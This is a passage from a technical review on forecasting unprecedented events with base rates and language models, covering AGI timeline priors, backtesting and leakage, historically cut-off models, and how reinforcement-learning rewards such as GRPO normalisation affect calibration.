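The conjectures provide the best data, but Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture resembles building AGI. The most relevant class gives a range from 0.5% to 12%. Davidson weighed the classes by judgment rather than by formula and settled on a first-year chance of about 1/300, which implies a chance of roughly 4% by 2036.

A forecaster can also assign weights to the classes and update them using the record. Suppose someone in 1956 found first-year chances of 1/50 and 1/1000 equally plausible. The probability of 64 years without success was 43% under the first assumption and 94% under the second. After those 64 years, the weights move from 50:50 to about 32:68, and the combined forecast for 2036 falls from 6.9% to 4.9%. Davidson combined several versions of the model this way, including some that measured effort by researchers'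 working time or computing power instead of calendar years. Those versions gave higher probabilities because both quantities were growing fast. The combined estimate was 8%, and other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

These figures date from 2021 and by design leave out the capabilities of AI systems, which some people consider the most important evidence. Davidson meant them as a starting point for adjustment. But they vary by a factor of 18, mostly because of different judgments about what AGI resembles.

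### Does the outside view improve forecasts?

Much of the early evidence came from large building projects. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the budgets of 258 transport projects with their final costs and found average overruns of about 45% for rail and 20% for roads. A planner who raises a new budget by the typical overrun corrects a bias that they would not find by studying the project's details. But a new railway has dozens of similar predecessors, so these results are little evidence that the method works for events that have none.

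The Good Judgment Project tested its training by experiment, on questions that were mostly one-off. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) reports that the project randomly assigned forecasters to no training, a module on imagining scenarios or a module on probability. The probability module took about 45 minutes and taught people to consider reference classes, average several estimates, and avoid overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Forecasters who took it were the most accurate, followed by those who took the scenario module and then those with no training. Among people working alone, the average Brier score in a question's first week was 0.20 with the probability module and 0.22 without training. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen et al., 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved scores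 by 6% to 11% over four yearly tournaments.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from reference classes. In the first year, among forecasters who answered more than 30 questions, the scenario module helped about as much as the probability module, although the scenario module did not teach reference classes. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could mark which of the principles they had learned they used for each forecast. Kokotajlo (2019) points out in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that using reference classes was the only principle significantly correlated with better accuracy. The correlation may not be causal, since forecasters may have used reference classes mostly on questions where good ones were easy to find.

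The experiment also covered a limited range of questions. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and Kokotajlo notes that the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. The training results therefore don't cover slow questions or very improbable events.

### Base rates and language models

Telling a language model to start from a base rate has helped less. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions that resolved within weeks. In a simple comparison with a plain prompt, a prompt to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the case lowered the average Brier score by 0.016, a statistically significant gain. In the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, the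 gain was 0.011 and not significant. A prompt to consider several reference classes had no significant effect, and one that encouraged explicit Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.03. Combining the better prompts did not reliably help either, even when the researchers added two reasoning models.

The choice of questions may explain part of this. Some, for example, were about whether a French weather station would be warmer in a week. Such questions have thousands of precedents, but the base rate is close to 50%, so it is almost no help to a model in predicting the answer.

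Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested whether base rates help an agent that can search the web and retrieve data. The questions in this test asked how a recorded quantity, such as a share price or a chess rating, would change over a period of up to three months. Murphy calculated a base rate for each type of question, for instance 23% for any increase in recorded conflict and 0% for a tenfold spike. The base rates alone had a Brier score of about 0.17 when used as forecasts, compared with about 0.14 for the full agent. But giving the agent the base rates had a "negligible effect", because it found better information by itself. The experiment did not test whether an agent can choose a sensible reference class when no long data series exists, which is the harder task for one-off questions.

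Developers still include the base-rate step. Ye and colleagues tell the agents in *Forecast-Dojo* to settle on a base rate before considering the details, so that a vivid but untypical story does not dominate. Finding that rate is often the hard part. In *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of people who build forecasting bots, several builders said they start from prediction market prices, but one complained that the market's question and criteria often differ slightly from those of the question being forecast. Even when they match, a market price is a forecast rather than a frequency, so it cannot replace a count of past cases.

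### When every class looks wrong

For a sufficiently new event, a critic can reject every proposed reference class. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an online explanation of Davidson's method, called the method useless. The commenter argued that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" of AGI, let alone to connect its probability with the success of later trials. Research is indeed unlike drawing from an urn, because each year's work builds on the work before it. The chance of success might therefore be nil for decades and then rise steeply.

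Davidson agrees that a constant yearly chance of success is unrealistic but doubts that assuming one distorts the result much. In an alternative model, researchers had to complete several steps in order. The yearly chance of success started much lower than in the simple model, but after a few decades the chances in the two models were within a factor of two of each other. This happened because someone who does not know how many steps remain cannot rule out that only one does. Davidson tried only a few models of this kind and does not regard the argument as conclusive.

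Kokotajlo cites the tournament results, which suggest that people are usually wrong when they insist that a geopolitical situation, such as the war in Syria, is unprecedented and that historical averages are useless. He concedes that they may be right about advanced AI, but still recommends using the outside view far more than comes naturally, because the habits that worked in the tournaments seem to be general ways of finding the truth.

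Whether an event is new also depends on how it is described. AGI would be the first of its kind, but it is also one of many ambitious goals that a research field has set itself. A critic who rejects that reference class should be able to explain why it is misleading and in which direction. For example, if the reason is that AI can speed up AI research, the record of earlier technologies gives too low a rate, and the forecaster can raise the estimate. But the size of that adjustment is a guess, and for the most novel events it may affect the forecast more than the base rate does.

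Even when an event cannot repeat, researchers can test the procedure for forecasting it by applying that procedure to other events. Davidson did a rough version of this by asking what the method would predict for ten transformative technologies at once, and capped the first-year chance at 1/100 because a higher value would imply more breakthroughs per decade than seemed credible. A stronger test would apply one fixed procedure to dozens of past goals, using only what people knew at the time, and score the forecasts. Those goals would have to include failures, whereas the 11 research efforts on Davidson's list, which took a median of 75 years to complete, all succeeded.

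## Turning past events into training and test questions

Developers can ask a language model to forecast events whose outcomes they already know, as long as those events happened after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. Suppose the cutoff is January 2025 and the developers are working in December 2025. They can give the model the news up to March, ask whether a ceasefire will hold until June, and score the answer immediately. Using the score to measure the model's skill is called backtesting. They can also use the score as a reward in training. Each month of news supplies many new one-off events to ask about.

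### From a news article to a scored question

Backtests need many questions, and people write them slowly. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave nearly all of the work to AI agents that can search the web. The researchers started in autumn 2025 with 2,500 "seeds" (texts that suggest topics), made up of 2,000 news articles and 500 explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies.

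| Step | What happens | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | A text suggests a topic | 2,500 |
| Draft | An agent researches the topic and proposes one to seven rough questions | 14,073 |
| Resolution criteria | Another agent adds exact dates, thresholds and sources | 14,073 |
| Filters | More agents rate the questions, and software removes duplicates | 1,499 |
| Resolution | After the deadline, agents look up the answers | 1,494 |

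An article about a measles outbreak, for instance, might lead to the question of whether US health authorities will report at least 2,000 cases for the year. The drafting agent needs web search because models working from memory proposed questions that made no sense, such as whether a space mission would launch in 2025 after the organisers had moved it to 2026. The filters removed almost nine in ten questions, keeping only those with the top rating for quality, clarity and how easily another agent could resolve them.

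Three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro then looked up each answer, and a different model stepped in when they disagreed. The models resolved 436 questions as yes and 1,058 as no, and annulled five. A human expert checked 100 of the answers and found two that were wrong and two questions that the models should have annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, which is good by human standards, since the figure is about 8% on the forecasting platform Metaculus.

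For rare events, however, even a few wrong answers matter. If 2% of the recorded answers are wrong, impossible events will appear to happen 2% of the time. A model trained on those records will learn to predict about 2% for a catastrophe whose true chance is 0.1%, which is about twenty times too high.

The questions distinguished stronger models from weaker ones. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. Always forecasting the base rate of 29% would have scored 0.21. But all the models gave yes too high a probability, with average forecasts between 37% and 42%. One possible reason is that many questions asked whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, which almost never happened.

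Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions before the events and waited up to three months for the answers, so the outcomes could not influence the choice of questions. They also saved the evidence agents gathered in October so they could test a later model on the same information. Writing questions after the events is faster. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, built a pipeline that can start from any past date, and used it to write 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. For regularly published statistics, a fixed rule sets the threshold from earlier values. One question, for example, was whether British economic growth would exceed the previous quarter's 0.6%. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other questions were written with the outcomes visible.

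With such a set, researchers can compare many systems within days. Wang and colleagues tested agents built on eight recent models and found that searching for evidence improved every agent's Brier score. The gain was largest for the models that read the most pages, and was only weakly related to how well a model forecast without searching. The best agent's squared error was still only about 31% lower than the error from always answering 50%. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than that constant answer.

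### How later information leaks in

A backtest measures foresight only if nothing from after the forecast date reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard this is to guarantee when a model can search the web. The paper describes a search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020. The first result had the wrong date and contained later information. Another result was an article on how the US Electoral College works, which became relevant to that date only after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The article contained no later information, but its high rank was a clue to the later event. A date filter cannot remove this kind of leakage, because today's search engines rank old pages using what has happened since.

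A frozen archive solves part of the problem. Agents in *FutureSim* (2026) have no web search and can read only news articles published up to the simulated date. In BTF-2, the second version of the Bench to the Future backtest, agents search pages that the developers collected while each question was still open. But the search tool still ranks those pages using live Google results, so later events can affect the order, as Wang and colleagues point out and BTF-2's developers acknowledge.

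Archives also miss useful pages. Wang and colleagues therefore combined an archive of 20 million news pages with live search, and had a separate model check the date of each live page without seeing the question. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. It then reviewed a sample of 3,087 pages more carefully and found that only 0.5% had passed the first check despite containing later information.

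Information can also leak in through the model's training data, which may cover events after the stated cutoff. Developers publish cutoff dates as a guide for users and do not guarantee them. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model replied that it knew of no meeting between the US and Chinese presidents that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the presidents' meeting to 15 November. They note that it may have been a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. They recommend using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or only events after the model's release.

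### Questions that depend on their answers

Writing questions from later news creates another problem, because newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from a set called Daily Oracle about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, so a reader can guess from the question alone that the answer is yes. To measure such clues, they trained a small 2021 language model on Daily Oracle's multiple-choice questions, without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model trained on such questions could therefore score well by learning the question writers' habits, which wouldn't help it answer real questions about the future.

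Some selection happens even when people wrote the questions in advance. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replayed questions from the prediction market Polymarket, using only Reddit posts from before the forecast date as evidence. Of 3,427 resolved markets, it kept 216 in which earlier posts strongly supported the side that turned out to be right. Leaving out the markets where the evidence was misleading makes evidence look more reliable than it is. *Hindcast* also balanced the yes and no outcomes, although 83% of the resolved markets had ended in a no. A forecaster who was well calibrated on the original markets would give far too many low probabilities on the balanced set. A model trained on that set would learn to expect about half of all proposed events to happen.

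Question sets can also concentrate on a few topics. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, a widely used collection, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed two templates, such as whether a country would have more violent events of a certain type in the next 30 days than its recent average. Skill at forecasting monthly counts may not carry over to forecasting whether two particular states will go to war.

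Questions on different topics can still depend on the same event if they all come from the same period. Paleka and colleagues imagine a model in 2024 that forecasts dozens of US policy questions for 2025. A well-calibrated model would allow for either candidate winning the presidential election. An overconfident model that treats one candidate's win as certain would have about an even chance of scoring better on the whole set. If developers test many models and keep the best, they may select an overconfident one that happened to guess right. Testing over several separate periods reduces this risk, but the date from which the model forecasts has to move too, so that the tests don't all depend on the same election.

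### A backtest with measured leakage

Murphy's study of forecasting agents, first published in April 2026, carefully backtested an agent on 400 ForecastBench questions dated 26 October or 9 November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. Half came from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and the other half were about recorded data, such as share prices, at horizons of 7, 30 or 90 days. The agent keeps a short written summary of its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open, and updates it after each search.

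Murphy used four defences against leakage. The search engine excluded later pages, a second model removed results whose content was too recent, the data tools stopped at the forecast date, and the software blocked web pages that might show the answer. A third model then checked the results from the October questions. It judged that 21 of the 1,377 results the agent had seen (1.5%) contained later information, affecting 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web (18%). The share of questions affected matters more, because one leaked page can give away an answer. The filtering also removed 577 results that the third model considered harmless. No human verified the third model's judgments.

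The main comparison was with a baseline that used no language model. For the market questions it copied the current price or crowd forecast, and for the data questions it gave the base rate. Murphy measured accuracy on the Brier index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

which gives 50 to someone who always answers 50% and 100 to a perfect forecaster. The agent scored 73.3 and the baseline 69.9, a statistically significant difference. Three other leading AI systems did not significantly beat the baseline.

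Most of the agent's advantage came from the data questions, where it gained 4.5 points. On the market questions, which are closer to the one-off questions that matter here, it gained 2.3 points. This difference was not significant, though a sample of only 200 market questions is too small to rule out a real improvement. The agent could also see the market price, so its high score on those questions mostly reflects human forecasts. Live tests would avoid the remaining leakage, but researchers would have to wait for the answers.

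### Why the horizon is short

A backtest cannot have a longer horizon than the time since the model's knowledge cutoff. If the cutoff was a year ago, developers can start one-month questions at any point in the first eleven months after it, but eleven-month questions only in the first month. They cannot backtest the model on ten-year questions.

Training on longer questions that happened to resolve early introduces a severe bias. Imagine 1,000 questions about whether various events will happen within ten years, each with a 30% chance spread evenly over the period. After one year, about 30 of the events have happened. Those questions have resolved yes and the other 970 are still open, so a model trained only on the resolved ones would see a frequency of 100% instead of 30%. Paleka and colleagues found a milder form of this bias in a 2024 dataset, where at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved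 early. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If that question resolved by early 2024, it could only have resolved yes. Developers can avoid the bias by using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by now, which excludes any question with a deadline still in the future.

The period available for backtesting is also shrinking. Paleka and colleagues report that developers now train models on text from closer to the release date and replace them sooner. If developers start updating models continuously, backtesting may become impossible. How far ahead a question resolves affects accuracy even within a few months. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), accuracy fell gradually from questions resolving in May to those resolving in August.

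Telling a current model to ignore everything it learned after, say, 2015 does not get around the limit. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested such instructions with nine models and 470 resolved Metaculus questions. The models did not do equally well on questions resolved before and after their real cutoffs, as they would have if the instructions had worked. A ten-year question with a known answer therefore needs a model trained on nothing from the past ten years.

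### Models trained only on older text

Existing models that old are far too weak, so several groups have trained new ones on text from before a chosen date. The models in this table are small. An outside estimate puts GPT-5.4, one of the models Murphy tested, at about two trillion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), more than a hundred times as many as the largest model in the table.

| Model | Knowledge stops | Parameters | Longest possible horizon in 2026 | Test of foresight |
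|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT | 2013 to 2024, in yearly versions | 1.3 billion | about 13 years | next-day share returns |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | about 96 years | surprise at later events |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | about 113 years | surprise at later events |

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents another such model, limited to text up to 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish models, also lists TiMaGPT, with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and Ranke-4B, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

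But researchers have so far made little use of these long horizons. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked their models whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares and compared the answers with the next day's returns. The version trained on text from after the events predicted returns better than the others, confirming that leakage inflates results. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes the effect as "relatively modest" in a similar financial setting. Neither result is much evidence about forecasts over ten years.

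Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, come closer to a long-range test. They measured how improbable descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were under the model. Improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But this does not measure calibration, since the model gave no probabilities for questions with fixed criteria. Some of the improbability may also come from unfamiliar language. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that TypewriterLM did better on a test of everyday reasoning when they rewrote the test in old-fashioned prose, while modern models did worse.

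These models are also weak and have some leakage. In one test, TypewriterLM correctly dated and explained only about 6% of the events before its cutoff, and talkie about 35%. Yet TypewriterLM produced information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, because some library catalogues date a whole journal by its first year, and later volumes were therefore included in its training text. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, although The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that it describes such a war as unlikely. Murphy thinks talkie reasons and uses tools too poorly to forecast reliably. Levine and colleagues expect to do much better, and estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

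A stronger model would still have few separate periods to learn from. To train on ten-year questions and then test fairly on later ones, developers could start with a model whose knowledge stops in 2006, reward its forecasts using events up to 2016, and test it on questions posed in 2016 that had resolved by 2026. That single test uses twenty years of history. There have been only nine full decades since 1930, and in each of them a few developments, such as the Second World War, affected the answers to many questions.

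## Training models on resolved questions

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, developers score a model's forecasts against what happened and use the score as the reward. Since 2025, several groups have trained models this way on sets of roughly 1,000 to 110,000 questions, and most report better accuracy and calibration. But a routine step in a popular training algorithm makes models overconfident, even when the score is proper.

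### How a model learns from one outcome

In each round, the model receives a question, usually with some news from before the forecast date, and answers it several times. The studies of world events below used between 4 and 16 answers per question, where they report the number. Training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. Researchers call an answer's score minus that average its advantage.

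Comparing answers within a group removes some of the luck. When something improbable happens, nearly every answer scores badly, so the average falls too and only the differences between the answers count.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model answers 60% once and 80% once. The reward is the negative Brier score.

| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 60% | Reward for 80% | Advantage of 80% | Advantage divided by the spread |
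|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.16 | −0.04 | +0.06 | +1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.14 | −1 |
| Average | | | | 0 | +0.4 |

The 80% answer gains 0.06 if the event happens and loses 0.14 if it doesn't. Over many such questions the gains and losses cancel (0.7 × 0.06 − 0.3 × 0.14 = 0), so training favours neither answer. This is correct, because both answers are equally far from 70%.

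### Why dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

The table's last column shows the results for GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that became popular for training models on mathematics. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which puts all questions on the same scale and steadies training. But in this example, the division makes the large loss count no more than the small gain. The 80% answer now has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the model learns to prefer it.

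The same happens in larger groups. Suppose the answers lie close together around a mean m, with a standard deviation s, and one of them is m + d. To a good approximation, its advantage is 2(1 − m)d if the event happens and −2md if it does not. If the true probability is q, the expected advantage without the division is

q × 2(1 − m)d − (1 − q) × 2md = 2(q − m)d.

Training favours higher answers when the model's average answer, m, is below the true probability, q, and lower answers when m is above q. This effect stops when m equals q.

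The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − m)s if the event happens and 2ms if it does not. Dividing by it cancels the factors (1 − m) and m, which leaves

q × d/s − (1 − q) × d/s = (2q − 1)d/s.

The model's current average no longer affects whether training pushes its answers up or down. If q is above 50%, training favours higher answers no matter how high they already are, and the model drifts towards 100%. If q is below 50%, it drifts towards 0%, so it would end up giving the same answer to a 30% risk of war as to a 0.1% risk.

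Switching to the log score doesn't help, because the division removes the size of each gain or loss and leaves only its direction. In effect, this turns any proper score into the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. That score is improper because someone who believes 70% expects to score best by saying 100%.

In *AlphaBet*, published in October 2026, Ye and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a more general route. They show that the division makes the model aim at a distorted target. To find this target, they divide each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards the group would receive under that outcome, and rescale the results to add up to one. For a yes/no question whose answers lie close together around m, this formula becomes

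target odds = true odds × odds of m.

If the true probability is 70% and the model's answers average 70%, the target is odds of (7/3)², or 49 to 9, which is 84%. When the average reaches 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. The two analyses agree, since the target lies above the model's average whenever q is above 50%. The derivation above holds for groups of any size but assumes the answers are close together. The *AlphaBet* formula allows any spread but assumes a very large group, and it also covers questions with more than two possible answers. On those questions, the division can cause overconfidence, but it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one answer to another.

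The proof extends one for yes/no questions in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* by Bereket and Leskovec (2025), who also tested the effect on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with a known rate of yes answers. After training with the division, the model's forecasts were 1% for every category with a rate below 50% and 99% for every category above it, the most extreme answers it could give. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. This measure groups forecasts and averages the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, so 0.239 means an average gap of about 24 percentage points. They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

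In both experiments, the division hardly changed how often the model's forecast was on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who looks only at that number would miss the problem.

The effect also appears with real events. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division and got Brier scores of 0.763 and 0.673, respectively, on the scale from 0 to 2. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division was worse than no training. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report that standard GRPO put 39% of a model's forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. One forecast gave exactly a 0% chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, although the model's reasoning described this as only extremely unlikely.

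Extreme forecasts are harmful when the evidence does not justify them, but they can be accurate. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports that on 126 Polymarket questions, 45% of the market's forecasts favoured one side with more than 80% confidence, and that side was right 95% of the time.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division, and all four projects in the next table did so, at least in their main runs. Bereket and Leskovec got equally good calibration from two other algorithms that don't divide by the spread. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, and PPO compares it with a separate model's estimate of the expected reward. But removing the division can make training less stable. Turtel and colleagues' model began to mix Chinese into its English and to write gibberish. After they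 added penalties for this, 13% of the forecasts were extreme.

### What training gained on real events

Two more projects trained models on yes/no questions about world events. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 questions generated from news, with the log score as the reward. The forecasting company Mantic described its own training in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. The table gives the main results of both projects, *AlphaBet*, and the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues.

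| Study | Model | Training questions | Test questions | Score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 14 billion parameters | 10,000 from Polymarket and 100,000 generated | 1,265 from Polymarket | Brier 0.215 to 0.190 | 0.089 to 0.062 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3, 32 billion | 5,120 generated | 293 from Metaculus | Brier 0.247 to 0.179 | 0.218 to 0.104 |
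| Same study | Same model | Same questions | 500 generated | Brier 0.243 to 0.198 | 0.173 to 0.060 |
| Thinking Machines, with Mantic | gpt-oss, 120 billion | about 10,000 generated | a Metaculus tournament for AI systems | Metaculus score 38.6 to 45.8 (higher is better) | |
| Ye and colleagues, *AlphaBet* | GLM-4.5-Air, 106 billion | 1,028 events from Polymarket, on 3,965 dates | 230 events from Polymarket, on 797 dates | Brier 0.731 to 0.626 (scale 0 to 2) | |

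After training, relatively small models did at least as well as much larger ones. The 14-billion-parameter model, with its forecasts averaged over seven attempts, was more accurate than o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of late 2024, which had a Brier score of 0.202. The trained Qwen3 beat an untrained version with seven times as many parameters. But neither the 14-billion-parameter model nor the trained agent in *AlphaBet* was as accurate as the prediction market. The market's Brier score in the 2025 study was 0.151. In *AlphaBet*, the market's average log score was better than the agent's by 0.73 before training and by 0.40 afterward.

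In *Future-as-Label*, training improved the model's Brier score on Metaculus questions by 27% and halved its calibration error. Much of the improvement in Brier score may come from better calibration. Before training, the model scored 0.247, hardly better than always answering 50%. Its probabilities were off by 22 percentage points on average, and because the Brier score squares such gaps, they account for at least about 0.22², or 0.05, of that score. Correcting the probabilities in hindsight, without improving the model's ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, could have lowered the score to about 0.20, most of the way to the 0.179 that training achieved.

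*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent trained to search for evidence on about 2,100 questions. Its calibration error fell by 30% to 40% in every variant tested, for example from 0.170 to 0.103 when it could neither search nor see the market price. But its Brier score was only slightly better than that of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model (0.254 against 0.256).

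Ye and colleagues tried to test separately whether their agent had learned to find better evidence and to draw better probabilities from it. They had several models forecast from the articles that the trained and untrained agents had found. For every model, the trained agent's articles improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. When both versions of the agent read the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better. It still scored 0.035 better when neither version had articles, so part of what it learned was how confident to be about questions of this kind.

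Training on several dates per event also helped. The agent forecast each event three to ten times as the deadline approached, and every forecast earned its own reward. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, which is worse than 0.626 with several dates. This is a simple way to get more out of each resolved question, although it adds no independent outcomes.

The Mantic result is harder to compare with the others. On the Metaculus scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training improved the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, which is equivalent to lowering its log score from about 0.43 to 0.38. The trained model slightly outscored Gemini 3 Pro, the best untrained model in the comparison. Before training, Mantic's research agents had gathered a summary of the evidence on each question, and the model also had a tool for describing when an event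 might happen. Without the summaries and the tool, training added 3 points instead of 7.

However, the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025. The test questions were new to the model, but its training rewards had been based on events from the same months and later, so it could have learned some facts about the test period, such as which government was in power. Turtel and colleagues ruled this out in both of their studies by testing only on forecasts dated after the training period.

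### Which score to use as the reward

Mantic found that training was steadier with the Brier score than with the log score. The formulas for the two scores may explain this. When a model's answers are all close to 1% and the event happens, the difference in reward between any two of them is about fifty times as large under the log score as under the Brier score. With the log score, a single unexpected event can therefore change the model a lot.

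The Brier score has the opposite weakness. The expected push is 2(q − m)d, which is proportional to the error in percentage points. If their answers are equally spread out, a model that says 1% when the truth is 0.1% is pushed less than a twentieth as hard as a model that says 90% when the truth is 70%. Training therefore corrects errors on everyday questions long before it corrects a tenfold error about a rare catastrophe.

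Practical safeguards can make the log score fail for rare events too. *Future-as-Label* limited the model's forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. When Ye and colleagues tested the log score, they instead treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when computing the reward, to keep it finite. They prove that this makes the score improper. If an event has a 0.05% chance, forecasts of 0.05% and 0% receive the same penalty when it happens, and 0% scores slightly better when it doesn't. A model trained on enough such questions would learn to call the event impossible. Their main results use the Brier score, which doesn't need a floor.

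Open-ended questions, such as who will become Ukraine's next prime minister, require a different reward because the model has to name an answer as well as give a probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes training OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 52,000 such questions and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus. The paper compares three rewards. Rewarding only correct answers led the model to state confidence levels that scored worse than always stating 0%. A version of the Brier score gave much better calibration, but the model answered "Unknown" with a confidence near zero on about 40% of the questions.

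The reason is that this score gives very little reward for a good guess on a hard question. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p². For a 10% guess that is 0.01, only slightly more than the zero it gets for "Unknown". The developers therefore added one point for each correct answer, which raises the expected reward for the guess to 0.11. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly. With this reward, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%, accuracy rose, and calibration stayed as good as before.

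On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster scored better on a version of the Brier score than gpt-oss-120b, a model fifteen times its size. But when Ye and colleagues used the same method to train GLM-4.5-Air on news questions, its Brier score on multiple-choice questions from Polymarket got worse, from 0.731 to 0.765, although it improved on another benchmark. The trained model searched less than the untrained one, so they suspect it had learned to rely on articles it was given. The scoring may also have put it at a disadvantage, because the model gave a probability for only one answer and the researchers divided the rest equally among the others.

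### When training damages calibration

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, conclude that reinforcement learning degrades calibration in practice. Their conclusion is partly about other rewards, since they cite earlier work in which developers rewarded models for correct answers or for pleasing human raters. Neither reward encourages honest probabilities. The OpenForecaster comparison supports this part of their argument.

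Singh and colleagues' own experiment is more of a challenge, because it used the Brier score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at each point in an American football game, the probability that the team with the ball would win. Rewarding the model according to who won made its calibration worse. They attribute this to a single result being a very noisy signal, and to the reward on the final number making the written reasoning before it incoherent.

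Noise alone does not bias the training, because its effects cancel out over many separate outcomes. But every play in a football game shares the same final result, so thousands of plays may contain only a few dozen outcomes. The studies of world events had at least a thousand. Their models also tended to start with poor calibration, which even a noisy signal can improve. These differences may explain why the results conflict, but nobody has tested this directly.

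Singh and colleagues solved the noise problem by replacing the result of the game with the share of past games that teams won from similar situations. They also prevented the training program from changing the reasoning. The model then became as well calibrated as the betting market. Its Brier score matched that of a simple table of past frequencies.

This remedy works because football situations recur thousands of times, whereas a one-off question has no comparable table of past outcomes. Developers could instead reward the model for matching a base rate, but someone would have to choose the reference class, and the model would learn that person's choice. Xu and colleagues add that even where similar cases exist, an average over a limited number of them is noisy.

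The damage to reasoning may be a more general problem. Training adjusts the entire answer, but the score depends only on the final number, so training also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to produce a good number. This may be related to the gibberish that Turtel and colleagues had to suppress. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their calibrated models did not necessarily reason rigorously about uncertainty. One alternative is to reward the reasoning steps too. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* penalised changes in probability that the evidence did not support. When the trained agent was at least 70% confident, it was right about as often as the market was at the same level of confidence.

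Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a model called Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning from the same base model and on the same questions as OpenForecaster, but it was still overconfident. The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal activity to estimate whether the model's forecast will be correct. The probes' estimates were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The network therefore contains information about its own reliability that its stated confidence does not reflect.

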